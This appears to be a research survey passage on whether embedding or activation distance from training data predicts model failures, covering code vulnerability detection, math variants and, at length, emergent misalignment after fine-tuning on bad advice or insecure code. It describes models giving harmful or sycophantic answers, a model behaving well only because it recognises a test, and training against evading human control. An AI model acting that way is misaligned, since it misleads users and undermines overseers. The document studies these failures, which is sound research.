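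Two sequences with the same novelty score can have opposite results because, as with the repeating sine function, the underlying rule matters as well as the distance. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on F1 followed by F2 and tested it on F2 followed by F1. The model applied the operations in the order it was trained on, so all of its intermediate steps were wrong. Its final answers were still all correct, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer. When the researchers replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, none of the answers were correct.

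The results of Moisio and colleagues suggest another explanation for the failure on F2 F2. With two operations there are only four possible pairs, and the model saw three of them. Like the SCAN models trained with few verbs, the model may have seen too little variety to learn that any operation can follow any other. One could test this by training on dozens of operations and holding out a few pairs, which would leave the novelty score at 1.

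### New lengths and formats

Zhao and colleagues trained another model only on strings of four letters. It failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters, often because it added or dropped letters until its output had the familiar length. Edit distance was 0.18 for five letters and 0.33 for six. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps also failed on problems with a different number. Preparing the training text so that the model saw varied lengths improved results on new lengths, which again suggests that variety in training matters.

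Their measure of distance in length is descriptive. It starts from a formula for the error at length $L$,

$$\varepsilon(L)=\varepsilon_0+(1-\varepsilon_0)\left(1-e^{-(L-L_{\text{train}})^2/2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error at the training length and $\sigma$ is fitted to the results. They then define the distance as an increasing function of $\varepsilon(L)-\varepsilon_0$, the additional error. A greater distance therefore means more errors by definition. The plain difference in length, $|L-L_{\text{train}}|$, would have avoided this.

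The tests of new formats involved inserting meaningless symbols into the problems and deleting or replacing existing symbols. Accuracy fell as more of the input changed, and insertions did the most damage. Changes to the letters and operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding text. Distance from the training data is not the only possible cause of these drops, because replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol may also remove information the model needs for the answer.

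### Whether the results apply to large models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiments on models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter puzzles. These experiments respond to the objection that small models trained on such puzzles are weak evidence about large language models.

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
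|---|---|---|
| Familiar sequence of operations | 100% | 100% |
| New sequence of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Sequence with an unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the input | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% noise in the input | 1.1% | 0.2% |

These results show that a model pretrained on a huge amount of text can still learn the puzzles very narrowly. That answers part of the objection, since the failures aren't limited to tiny networks. But the fine-tuning was intensive, at 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats. A model that sees only two-step problems for that long may learn to always write two steps, even if it could handle other numbers of steps before. The test therefore measures distance from the fine-tuning data and doesn't show how far the original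 models could reason beyond their pretraining data.

The same test could not be used on the original models either, because the names of the operations had no meaning for them and their answers were random. A fairer comparison would explain both operations in the prompt and ask an unmodified model to combine them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data of the leading models is not public, so even for this comparison, nobody outside the companies could calculate a novelty score. Very little new data removed one of the small models' failures. They quickly learned the unseen sequence when it made up about 1.5 of every 10,000 fine-tuning examples.

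## Embedding distance and language-model errors in code and mathematics

The pretraining data of most large language models is not public, so researchers have to measure distance from other data. They can use the fine-tuning data, which they often choose themselves, or a set of questions that the model has already answered correctly.

Measuring distance from the fine-tuning data alone, or from solved questions, changes what the distance means. PostgreSQL, for example, is a widely used database program with public source code, so the pretraining data probably included it. Its code may still count as distant if researchers leave it out of the fine-tuning data. A distance from solved questions doesn't involve the training data.

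### Flawed functions and their repaired versions

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) measured distance from the fine-tuning data. The task was to decide whether a piece of C or C++ code contains a security flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They collected 8,065 pairs, each with a flawed function and its repaired version, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The two versions often differ by only a few symbols, so a model can't succeed by recognising a project's style.

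After fine-tuning, CodeBERT (125 million parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) were only 61% and 63% accurate on 845 test pairs. About half of the pairs involved no deliberate shift. The others contained a new pattern of repair, came from a project withheld from fine-tuning, or concerned flaws disclosed in 2024, later than those in the fine-tuning data.

To compare functions, the researchers first *whitened* CodeBERT's embeddings, which rescales them so that the training data vary equally in every direction. For an embedding $h(x)$, the whitened version is

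$$z(x)=(\Lambda+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training embeddings, the columns of $U$ are the directions in which they vary independently, $\Lambda$ holds the variances in those directions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the straight-line distance from the mean after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance. Ievtushenko and colleagues instead used the average cosine distance from a test function to its $k$ nearest training functions.

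They compared CodeBERT's layers, eight values of $k$, and the model before and after fine-tuning. The third layer before fine-tuning, with $k=1$, detected shifted code best, with an average AUC of 0.739 over the three shifts. The best result without whitening was 0.710. With $k=100$, no combination exceeded 0.598, which suggests that a function is familiar if it resembles even one training function.

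The 0.739 figure is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the best of many combinations, chosen on the test data. But the choice didn't use the models' errors, so the distance is still a predictor of those errors.

### Accuracy in ten distance groups

The researchers sorted the 1,690 test functions into ten equal groups by their distance in the third layer of the fine-tuned CodeBERT. The table shows that model's accuracy. The three middle rows are averages implied by the results for larger groups.

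| Distance group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 83% |
| 2 and 3 | 66% |
| 4 to 6 | 62% |
| 7 to 9 | 55% |
| 10 (farthest) | 48% |

Nearly half of the fall occurs between the nearest group and the next. The dataset has no exact duplicates, but the nearest group may still contain functions almost identical to training functions.

Distance was much less useful for predicting errors on individual functions, with an AUC of 0.593. This is partly because the flawed and repaired functions in each pair have nearly the same embedding, so they lie at about the same distance from the training data. If the model gives both the same answer, it gets exactly one right, and distance can hardly indicate which.

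On code from new projects, the model was 51.7% accurate but got both versions right in only 18.9% of pairs, so it must have given both versions the same answer in about 66% of pairs (twice the difference between those figures). The low 18.9% mostly shows that the model couldn't tell the versions apart, since a model that always gave both the same answer would be 50% accurate without getting any pair fully right. Ievtushenko and colleagues instead conclude that the model systematically misjudges repairs, because 18.9% is below the 25% expected from independent guesses.

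### New projects and later dates

| Shift | Average distance | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.49 | 39.5% |
| New repair pattern | about 0.65 | 22.5% |
| New project | about 0.65 | 18.9% |
| Later date | 0.705 | 19.8% |

The shifted code was farther from the training data and the model did worse on it, but the order of the three shifts by distance didn't match their order by difficulty. Code from 2024 was the most distant, yet the model was 57.4% accurate on it, compared with 51.7% on code from new projects. With only about 120 pairs from 2024 and 150 from new projects, this difference could partly be due to chance.

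The kinds of error also differed. On new projects, the model wrongly flagged 50.7% of repaired functions. On code from 2024, it more often missed real flaws (45.5%). Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar coding conventions move repaired functions closer to the flawed ones in the training data. New projects were the only group whose repaired functions lay closer, on average, to the centre of the flawed training functions than to the centre of the repaired ones.

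Among repaired functions, comparing the distance to flawed training examples with the distance to repaired ones predicted false alarms with an AUC of 0.636. However, fine-tuning had trained this embedding to place functions with the same label close together. A repaired function's closeness to flawed ones may therefore mostly reflect that the model has already classified it as flawed.

Accuracy also varied with the type of flaw. Functions with *use-after-free* flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, had a moderate average distance of 0.566, but the model was only 54.2% accurate on them and their repaired versions. For flaws involving null pointers, which don't refer to any valid memory, both the distance (0.659) and the accuracy (60.0%) were higher. Ievtushenko and colleagues call high distance "necessary but not sufficient" for severe failure, but the use-after-free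 result suggests that it isn't necessary. Recognising a use-after-free flaw may require tracking memory through more of the program than a short excerpt contains.

### Distance and confidence

The researchers also used CodeBERT's distances to predict Qwen's errors. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. They conclude that on distant code, CodeBERT's distance gives information about errors that Qwen's confidence would not.

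The study doesn't show whether distance or confidence predicts Qwen's errors better. Distance predicted them with an AUC of only 0.556, but the study gives no AUC for confidence, and average confidence can't substitute for one. Suppose Qwen's confidence averaged 0.85 on correct answers and 0.70 on wrong ones at every distance. Its overall average would then fall from 0.80 to 0.78 as errors became more common, which is close to the observed change, and confidence could still identify many of the errors.

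### Distance from correct answers

Mathematics problems allow a more controlled test, because researchers can change the names and numbers without changing the method of solution. In one template, the solver must find how long someone needs to peel and fry some shrimps, given that she peels 6 a minute and fries batches of 30 in 10 minutes each. For 90 shrimps, the answer is $90/6+(90/30)\times 10=45$ minutes. Changing the shrimps to onions, or 90 to 120, leaves the steps the same.

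In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) used 100 such templates from each of three datasets, covering school mathematics, finance and engineering. They generated 1,000 variations of each template and tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each template, they collected up to 200 of the tested model's correct answers, then measured how far its answers to other variations lay from this reference set.

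Their first measure is based on *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They count words, numbers and operators as single units, divide by the length of the longer text, and take the closest reference answer:

$$LD_{\min}(Y)=\min_k\frac{d_L(Y,Y_k)}{\max(|Y|,|Y_k|)} .$$

If the closest reference answer is "90 / 6 = 15", the answer "120 / 8 = 15" requires two substitutions in five units and has a distance of 0.4. The incorrect answer "120 / 8 = 14" has a distance of 0.6.

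The second measure is the Mahalanobis distance from an answer to the reference answers, computed using their mean and covariance. Each answer is represented by the model's internal activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers, averaged over the whole answer. The table gives AUCs for predicting the errors of Llama-3.1-8B. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a model, and *self-certainty* measures how strongly the model's predictions are concentrated on a few possible next words.

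| Measure | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Self-certainty of the answer | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Levenshtein distance of the answer | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the answer | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the question | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Mondorf and colleagues calculated each AUC within a template before averaging, so the results don't simply reflect differences in difficulty between templates. Distance was far better than perplexity and self-certainty for this model. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, where self-certainty had AUCs of 0.74, 0.62 and 0.62 on the three datasets and Mahalanobis distance had 0.87, 0.67 and 0.71.

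The comparison also favours distance because its reference set requires up to 200 answers known to be correct for each template, while perplexity and self-certainty require none. Someone with a single new problem could calculate perplexity and self-certainty but would have no reference set for measuring distance.

### What the reference set contributes

An answer counts as near if it resembles the model's own correct answers, which makes the test partly circular. A wrong solution usually contains steps that correct solutions don't, so comparing it with correct solutions is much like marking it against an answer key. The test isn't fully circular, because Mondorf and colleagues excluded the reference problems from it and didn't use the correctness of a test answer to calculate its distance.

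The measure also requires the model's answer, so it can detect errors only after the model has responded. A distance calculated from the question alone could forecast errors before the model answers, but it was barely better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.58 for the three Llama models. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether models fail on questions unlike those they have solved.

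To check how much the choice of reference answers matters, Mondorf and colleagues recalculated the Levenshtein distance for the school problems using another model's correct answers, and then using the solutions supplied with the templates. The AUC fell moderately in both cases, so using the tested model's own correct answers helps but isn't essential. The researchers suggest that each model has its own usual way of solving a problem, and that departures from it are a sign of error.

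They also used Mahalanobis distance to search for variations that a model would get wrong. Starting from one variation, they repeatedly changed names and numbers and kept the variations whose answers had the largest distances. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the variations kept was 0% for the median template.

Across all variations tried during the search, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower than on the original school problems, compared with 2.2% lower on random variations. The search is useful for finding weaknesses, but its results are not evidence that distance can predict them, because every round uses the model's answers.

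Distance did distinguish among problems that the model had already failed. Mondorf and colleagues took school problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, divided them into three groups by the distance of the model's answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on correct solutions to each group. They then tested the copies on other problems that the original model had failed.

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on the nearest third | Accuracy on the farthest third |
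|---|---|---|
| Nearest third | 78.2% | 36.8% |
| Farthest third | 73.7% | 85.7% |

Training on the nearest failures helped with the farthest failures much less than training on the farthest did. This suggests that the distance reflects how serious an error is, as well as whether there is one. But across all the test problems, training on only the farthest failures gave an accuracy of 83.0%, while training on a random mixture of near and far failures gave 86.2%.

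### When embedding distance misses a shift

An embedding distance can't detect a difference that the embedding has lost, as with the classifier that placed dogs among the cats. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens in image classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides of tissue. The features that distinguish slides from other photographs don't help the classifier tell one tissue from another, so training tends to suppress them. Most of the remaining variation lies in a few directions that separate the classes.

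These high-variance directions may not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A satellite photograph's embedding could resemble a tissue slide's in those directions and differ only in the suppressed ones, so the two images would have almost the same nearest-neighbour distance.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues puts a limit on the difference. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images that remains in the high-variance directions, and let $\tau^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared length of an embedding in all other directions. The theorem states that

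$$W_1(S_{\text{familiar}},S_{\text{unfamiliar}})\;\le\;L_k\,\varepsilon+4L_k\,\tau^2,\qquad L_k\le 1 .$$

Here $S$ is the nearest-neighbour distance, and $W_1$ is the average amount the scores of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. If $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are both small, the scores of the two groups must be similar.

The $\tau^2$ term is too small for ordinary distances, though it would work for squared ones. Suppose familiar test points coincide with training points, while unfamiliar ones lie 0.1 from them in a suppressed direction. Then $\varepsilon=0$, $\tau=0.1$, and the scores differ by 0.1, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.04. The last term should be proportional to $\tau$, as it is in the first step of the proof. The difference still shrinks as $\tau$ does, so the main idea still holds.

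Even a small difference in scores can be enough to detect unfamiliar points. In that example, every familiar point scores 0 and every unfamiliar one scores 0.1, so the AUC is 1. Detection fails when the familiar scores vary by much more than the difference. If points typically lie 0.5 from their nearest neighbour in a high-variance direction, moving one of them 0.1 in a suppressed direction raises its distance only to $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.51$.

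Whitening can magnify such a difference if the training data vary even less in the suppressed direction. Yang and colleagues argue that whitening can't solve the problem, because practical versions add a constant to each variance, which limits the magnification. This argument holds only if the constant is large enough compared with the squared difference.

In the researchers' own tests on eight datasets, distance still partly separated familiar images from those from unrelated sources. When each threshold was set to catch 95% of the unrelated images, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly flagged 35.0% of familiar images, and Mahalanobis distance 25.6%.

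The same threshold rule gave 1.1% false alarms with Mahalanobis distance in DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without class labels. But DINOv2 did worse than the classifier at detecting new classes within the same kind of image, such as an unfamiliar tissue, with 81.2% false alarms compared with 70.1%. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's embedding that doesn't distinguish the classes. This reduced the classifier's false alarms from 25.6% to 13.9% for unrelated images and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes.

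Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and the code experiment shows little sign of the same problem. The best fine-tuned version of CodeBERT detected shifted code with an AUC of 0.735, almost the same as the 0.739 before fine-tuning.

Embedding distance can miss a shift without missing an error. If fine-tuning taught a model to ignore variable naming style, distance might not detect a new style, but the new style wouldn't affect the model's answers either. By contrast, a tissue classifier is bound to give a wrong answer on a satellite photograph, so missing that shift would mean missing an error.

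### Similar questions with different success rates

An embedding that captures a question's subject well may not capture how difficult the question is for a model, since questions on similar subjects can differ in difficulty. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* when they tried to predict how often a prompt would produce correct answers. Their method finds questions with similar text embeddings and uses the results of comparable prompts on those questions as a starting estimate, then updates it with the new prompt's results on a few test questions.

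Choosing different similar questions can change the prediction considerably. Suppose a prompt leads to correct answers on three engineering questions. If a comparable prompt led to correct answers on 6 of 10 similar questions, a simple version of the method predicts a success rate of $(6+1+3)/(10+2+3)\approx 67\%$. If the similar questions came from chemistry instead, and the comparable prompt led to correct answers on 9 of 10, the prediction rises to 87%.

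Zheng and colleagues found that chemistry and engineering questions had very similar text, but prompts' success rates on them followed different distributions. Similar text therefore doesn't guarantee similar performance, though this one pair doesn't show that textual similarity is useless. Their method predicted success rates better than starting with no prior information or with information from all available tasks, even when it had no other questions from the tested domain. To limit the effect of misleading matches, it gives less weight to a comparable prompt whose success rate differs from the new prompt's results on the test questions. This requires a few questions with known answers from the new domain.

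## Activation distance and the spread of misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning

Researchers have used distance to forecast where a model that can give good advice will give harmful advice instead. They study *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples about one subject makes it give harmful answers about others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported this effect in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which gave misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored".

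Later studies produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice. In one dataset, a user planning a first skydive asks about training, and the assistant recommends skipping most of it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 prompts on other topics. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Since most answers were not misaligned, it would be useful to know beforehand which prompts are most likely to get misaligned ones.

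### Distance from the fine-tuning prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt lies from the harmful fine-tuning data. They ran the model, before fine-tuning, on the test prompts and the fine-tuning prompts, and recorded its internal activity (*activations*) in one layer at the end of each prompt. They then calculated the cosine distance from each test prompt's activation to the *centroid*, the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts.

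They sampled 2,000 candidate test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They told a small model to be evil, had it answer every prompt, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50 on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil). This removed prompts that leave little room for a harmful answer. GPT-5.4 scored the answers both here and in the main test.

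The main test covered 12 combinations of six models and four fine-tuning datasets. For each combination, Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's average distance with the average score of the fine-tuned model's answers. The Spearman correlation averaged −0.73, meaning the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so this pattern was largely absent.

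Li and colleagues also changed the format of the fine-tuning data while keeping its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as answers to people asking for advice. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average on the usual conversational test questions. This fits the idea that distance matters, since those questions are more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. But the format may also affect what the model learns. A model trained to write functions that return bad advice could learn a habit specific to writing functions rather than to giving advice.

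### How strong the relation is

Averaging over groups makes the correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts, because it removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. Suppose the scores fall in a straight line with distance, with independent random variation around the line. If the correlation for single prompts is $r$, the correlation between averages of $n$ neighbouring prompts is about

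$$r_n=\frac{r\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r^2}} .$$

A correlation of −0.22 for single prompts becomes −0.71 for groups of $n=20$ prompts, about as strong as the correlations Li and colleagues report. Distance may therefore only weakly predict how the model will answer a single prompt. CodeBERT's distances likewise predicted errors much better for groups of functions than for single functions.

For each combination, Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation. They could identify this layer only after scoring the fine-tuned model's answers, so the measure partly describes the results instead of predicting them. Selecting the best layer didn't create the correlation, which appeared in many layers, but it probably exaggerates the strength. Choosing the layer on some models and testing it on others would give a fairer estimate.

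The correlation could also arise because some prompts are more open-ended than others. "Write me a poem" allows many more harmful answers than "translate this sentence to French". For the three datasets of bad advice, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may have made those models give harmful answers to any prompt open-ended enough to allow them, whatever its distance. Open-endedness can't explain the results for insecure code, where it was not strongly related to distance. For the other datasets, comparing prompts that are about equally open-ended would help to separate the two explanations.

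The choice of distance formula can also reverse the correlation. For Gemma-3-27B fine-tuned on insecure code, straight-line distance made more distant prompts appear more dangerous, the opposite of the expected result. This model's activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. Cosine distance ignores length and gave the expected result.

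GPT-5.4's scores agreed moderately with those of human raters, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60 on 200 answers. Random errors in the scores would weaken the measured relation, so they are unlikely to have produced it.

### An evil character as the alternative

Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the adoption of an evil character, or *persona*. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with such a persona would behave badly at any distance. To test this, they made four original models behave badly without fine-tuning, either by telling them to be evil or by showing them eight evil answers. The table gives the correlations between distance and harm on all 2,000 prompts.

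| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona, citing the average correlation of −0.08 for the models told to be evil. But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, the instruction produced as strong a relation as fine-tuning did, and in Gemma, a strong relation in the opposite direction. The results show that fine-tuning has a more consistent effect than prompting. They don't rule out a persona that the model adopts more readily when a prompt resembles its fine-tuning data, which would also produce the correlations in the first column.

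### Small changes to a prompt

Activation distance hardly predicted changes in harm scores when the prompts differed in wording but not in meaning. Li and colleagues took eight standard test questions and either paraphrased them or added random tokens (pieces of words) to the end. The random tokens alone produced an average spread of 52 to 74 points in harm scores between versions of a question.

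They therefore looked for the direction in the original model's activations that best predicts harm. Two prompts can lie equally far from the centroid on opposite sides of it, and distance can't tell them apart. A direction $v$ can, because it gives them scores with opposite signs:

$$s(x)=\big(\bar h(x)-\bar c\big)^{\top}v .$$

Here $\bar h(x)$ is the original model's activation averaged over its answer to the prompt $x$, and $\bar c$ is the average of such activations for the fine-tuning data. A regression on the 822 prompts fitted $v$ to the fine-tuned model's harm scores, with a penalty on large values to limit overfitting. The table compares the two measures on the altered questions. A useful distance would have a strong negative correlation with harm, and a useful direction would have a strong positive one.

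| Model and fine-tuning data | Change to the question | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | added tokens | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | added tokens | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | added tokens | −0.12 | 0.75 |
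| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction did better in every case. Its predictions for the altered questions are real forecasts, since the regression didn't use those questions, but nobody can make them before the fine-tuning because they require the fine-tuned model's scores on hundreds of other prompts.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fitted a similar prediction, also using activations from before the fine-tuning, but tested it on single questions instead of groups. On questions left out of the fit, their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were, equivalent to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.71. A correlation of −0.22 would account for only 5%. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ from those of Li and colleagues, but it suggests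 that activations contain much more information about future misalignment than the distance to a centroid does.

A direction found in one fine-tuned model may not apply to another. In Olmo, the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers was similar in the model trained on medical advice and the one trained on financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but unrelated in the medical model and the one trained on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

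### A line between familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) forecast the spread of behaviour without measuring distance. They applied the idea behind accuracy-on-the-line to how often a model shows a behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice. The rate on a new subject should then have a linear relationship with the rate on the subject of the fine-tuning data, after both rates are probit-transformed.

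They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs and social problems. In separate experiments, they trained the models to be *sycophantic*, or to agree with users even when the users are wrong. For each pair of subjects, they varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The results for all five models fell roughly on the same line, which had an $R^2$ of 0.97 for medicine and DIY.

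The fit is this close partly because the settings varied so widely. The learning rates differed by a factor of up to a million, so some runs presumably barely changed the model while others made it unsafe nearly all the time. Points at both extremes make a line easier to fit, as very weak image classifiers did in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

A stricter test is to fit the line on four models and use it to predict the fifth. An $R^2$ below 0 means the predictions were worse than predicting the fifth model's average every time.

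| Behaviour | Tests | Median $R^2$ | Tests with $R^2$ below 0 | Median error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 |
| Sycophancy | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 |

The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, so the lower $R^2$ for unsafe advice doesn't mean its predictions were further off. The worst $R^2$, −6.81, came from predicting unsafe cooking advice in OLMo-3-7B after training on extreme sports. The rates in those runs varied so little that an error of 14 points made the predictions much worse than predicting the average rate every time.

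The rates also depend on what counts as unsafe. On 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY, the judge that Mukherjee and colleagues used marked 25.4% as unsafe, but only 4.3% were unsafe under the stricter criteria of Betley and colleagues. The points still followed a line under those criteria, but much of the behaviour may be careless advice rather than the open hostility that first drew attention to emergent misalignment. Going from careless medical advice to careless repair advice seems a smaller step than going from careless medical advice to hostility.

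### The effect of which layers are trained

Common ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model didn't change the line much. They reduced unsafe behaviour on new subjects mainly by reducing it on the familiar subject as well. Training only the last three layers did change the line, giving a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. For medicine and DIY, the slope was 0.37 after training the last three layers and 0.63 after training the first three.

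A lower slope doesn't always mean fewer unsafe answers on the new subject, as the next table shows. It uses these two slopes with an invented intercept of −0.8 for both lines.

| Unsafe answers, familiar subject | New subject, slope 0.63 (first layers) | New subject, slope 0.37 (last layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% | 37% |

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs whose rates of unsafe answers on the familiar subject were within two points of each other. Across all pairs, training the last layers reduced unsafe answers on new subjects by a median of only 2 points. Among pairs in which both runs gave unsafe answers at least half of the time on the familiar subject, the median reduction was 28 points.

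This result limits what distance can predict. Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data but in different layers have the same distance to every test prompt, because Li and colleagues measure distance in the original model. One copy may still be far more harmful on new subjects. Distance might rank the prompts correctly for both copies, but it can't show how harmful either one will be.

The line predicts a rate only for subjects on which other models have already been tested, and it gives the same forecast for every prompt about a subject. Distance requires no test results, so one could at least use it to choose which untested subjects to check first. If distance also predicted the line's slope and intercept, one could forecast rates for untested subjects, although the ten pairs of subjects in the unsafe-advice experiments would be few for testing this.

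### Whether trained good behaviour spreads

Developers also fine-tune models to behave well, and they want that behaviour to spread as widely as possible. If the effect of safety training weakens with distance, it will be least reliable in the situations least like its examples. The evidence on harmful fine-tuning doesn't show whether this happens, because the models had already received safety training. As Zhang and colleagues note, further fine-tuning can overwrite such training, so some of the harmful answers may come from losing good behaviour rather than learning bad behaviour.

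Some alignment researchers argue that how a situation differs from the training data matters as well as how much it differs. Suppose developers train a model on millions of varied requests, none of which gives it an opportunity to do serious harm unnoticed. A request that does would resemble the training data in almost every way except the one that matters. These researchers suggest adding training examples in which the model has to decide whether to take such an opportunity, for example by evading human control, and varying the unimportant details.

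The fitted direction's success on paraphrased questions supports the first part of this argument, as do the networks that failed at new radii but not at new angles. In practice, it is hard to know which directions matter before a failure occurs. Li and colleagues needed hundreds of scored answers to find one such direction. Very unusual scenarios can also look artificial, so a model may behave well in them only because it recognises a test.

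*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* shows that the apparent size of a shift can be a poor predictor of failure. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts between training and test data to examine *reward models*, which judge which of two responses is better and can supply the training signal for other models. "Extreme" shifts greatly changed the task or its difficulty, while "probing" shifts tested for specific mistakes.

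After fine-tuning on Python programming problems, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B judged answers about US history with 87% of the accuracy it could reach when trained directly on such questions. But after fine-tuning on general instructions and exam questions, it often preferred a disobedient response if the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, but the prompt includes an offer of $100 for using capitals. To a person, this prompt looks much closer to ordinary instructions than history questions do to programming problems.

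Clymer and colleagues didn't measure distance in activations, so their results don't show that such a measure would have failed. They also designed the probing shifts to expose mistakes, so the failure rate on them doesn't measure how common such mistakes are in normal use. A better predictor of accuracy was how often the model, before fine-tuning, gave the correct response a higher probability than the wrong one ($r=0.7$). Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, not on the probing ones. The models are now old, so current ones may not make the same mistakes.

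### Wrong goals on familiar data

Others argue that training can reward the wrong goal even on familiar data, so distance isn't the main problem. If human raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, a model that learns to please them will get a higher reward than one that learns to be honest. The model that pleases raters then behaves wrongly even on the training prompts, where the distance is zero. The raters' mistakes act like a concept shift, which no distance computed on inputs can detect. Proponents of this view also argue that mistakes in ability tend to get corrected, since code based on a wrong calculation fails when someone runs it, but that no similar feedback corrects a goal that differs slightly from the intended one.

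Some wrong goals agree with the right one on all the training data and differ only elsewhere. Distance could be a useful warning if the two goals differ mainly in situations far from that data. The $100 example suggests that they can also differ in a prompt that looks quite ordinary.

Distance between subjects would not predict the spread of sycophancy. After Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to agree with mistaken users about legal questions, the models were about as sycophantic on the other subjects tested, such as finance and sports, as on legal questions, whichever layers had been trained. In both the legal and medical training prompts, a user confidently states a false belief, so the models may have learned to respond to a feature that stays the same when the subject changes. A few legal questions based on false beliefs would have revealed the problem without testing an unfamiliar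 subject.

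## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

People are more likely to reward a wrong answer when a question is hard. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that people who have or are pursuing a PhD get up to 40% wrong on some physics problems. If people can reliably label only easy problems, developers may have to train a model on those and hope that it also learns to solve hard ones. This is a case of *scalable oversight*, the problem of training a model on tasks whose results people can't easily check. Distance here is the gap in difficulty between the training problems and the test problems.

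### Ways of grading difficulty

There is no single scale for difficulty. Hase and colleagues used seven gradings.

| Grading | What it records |
|---|---|
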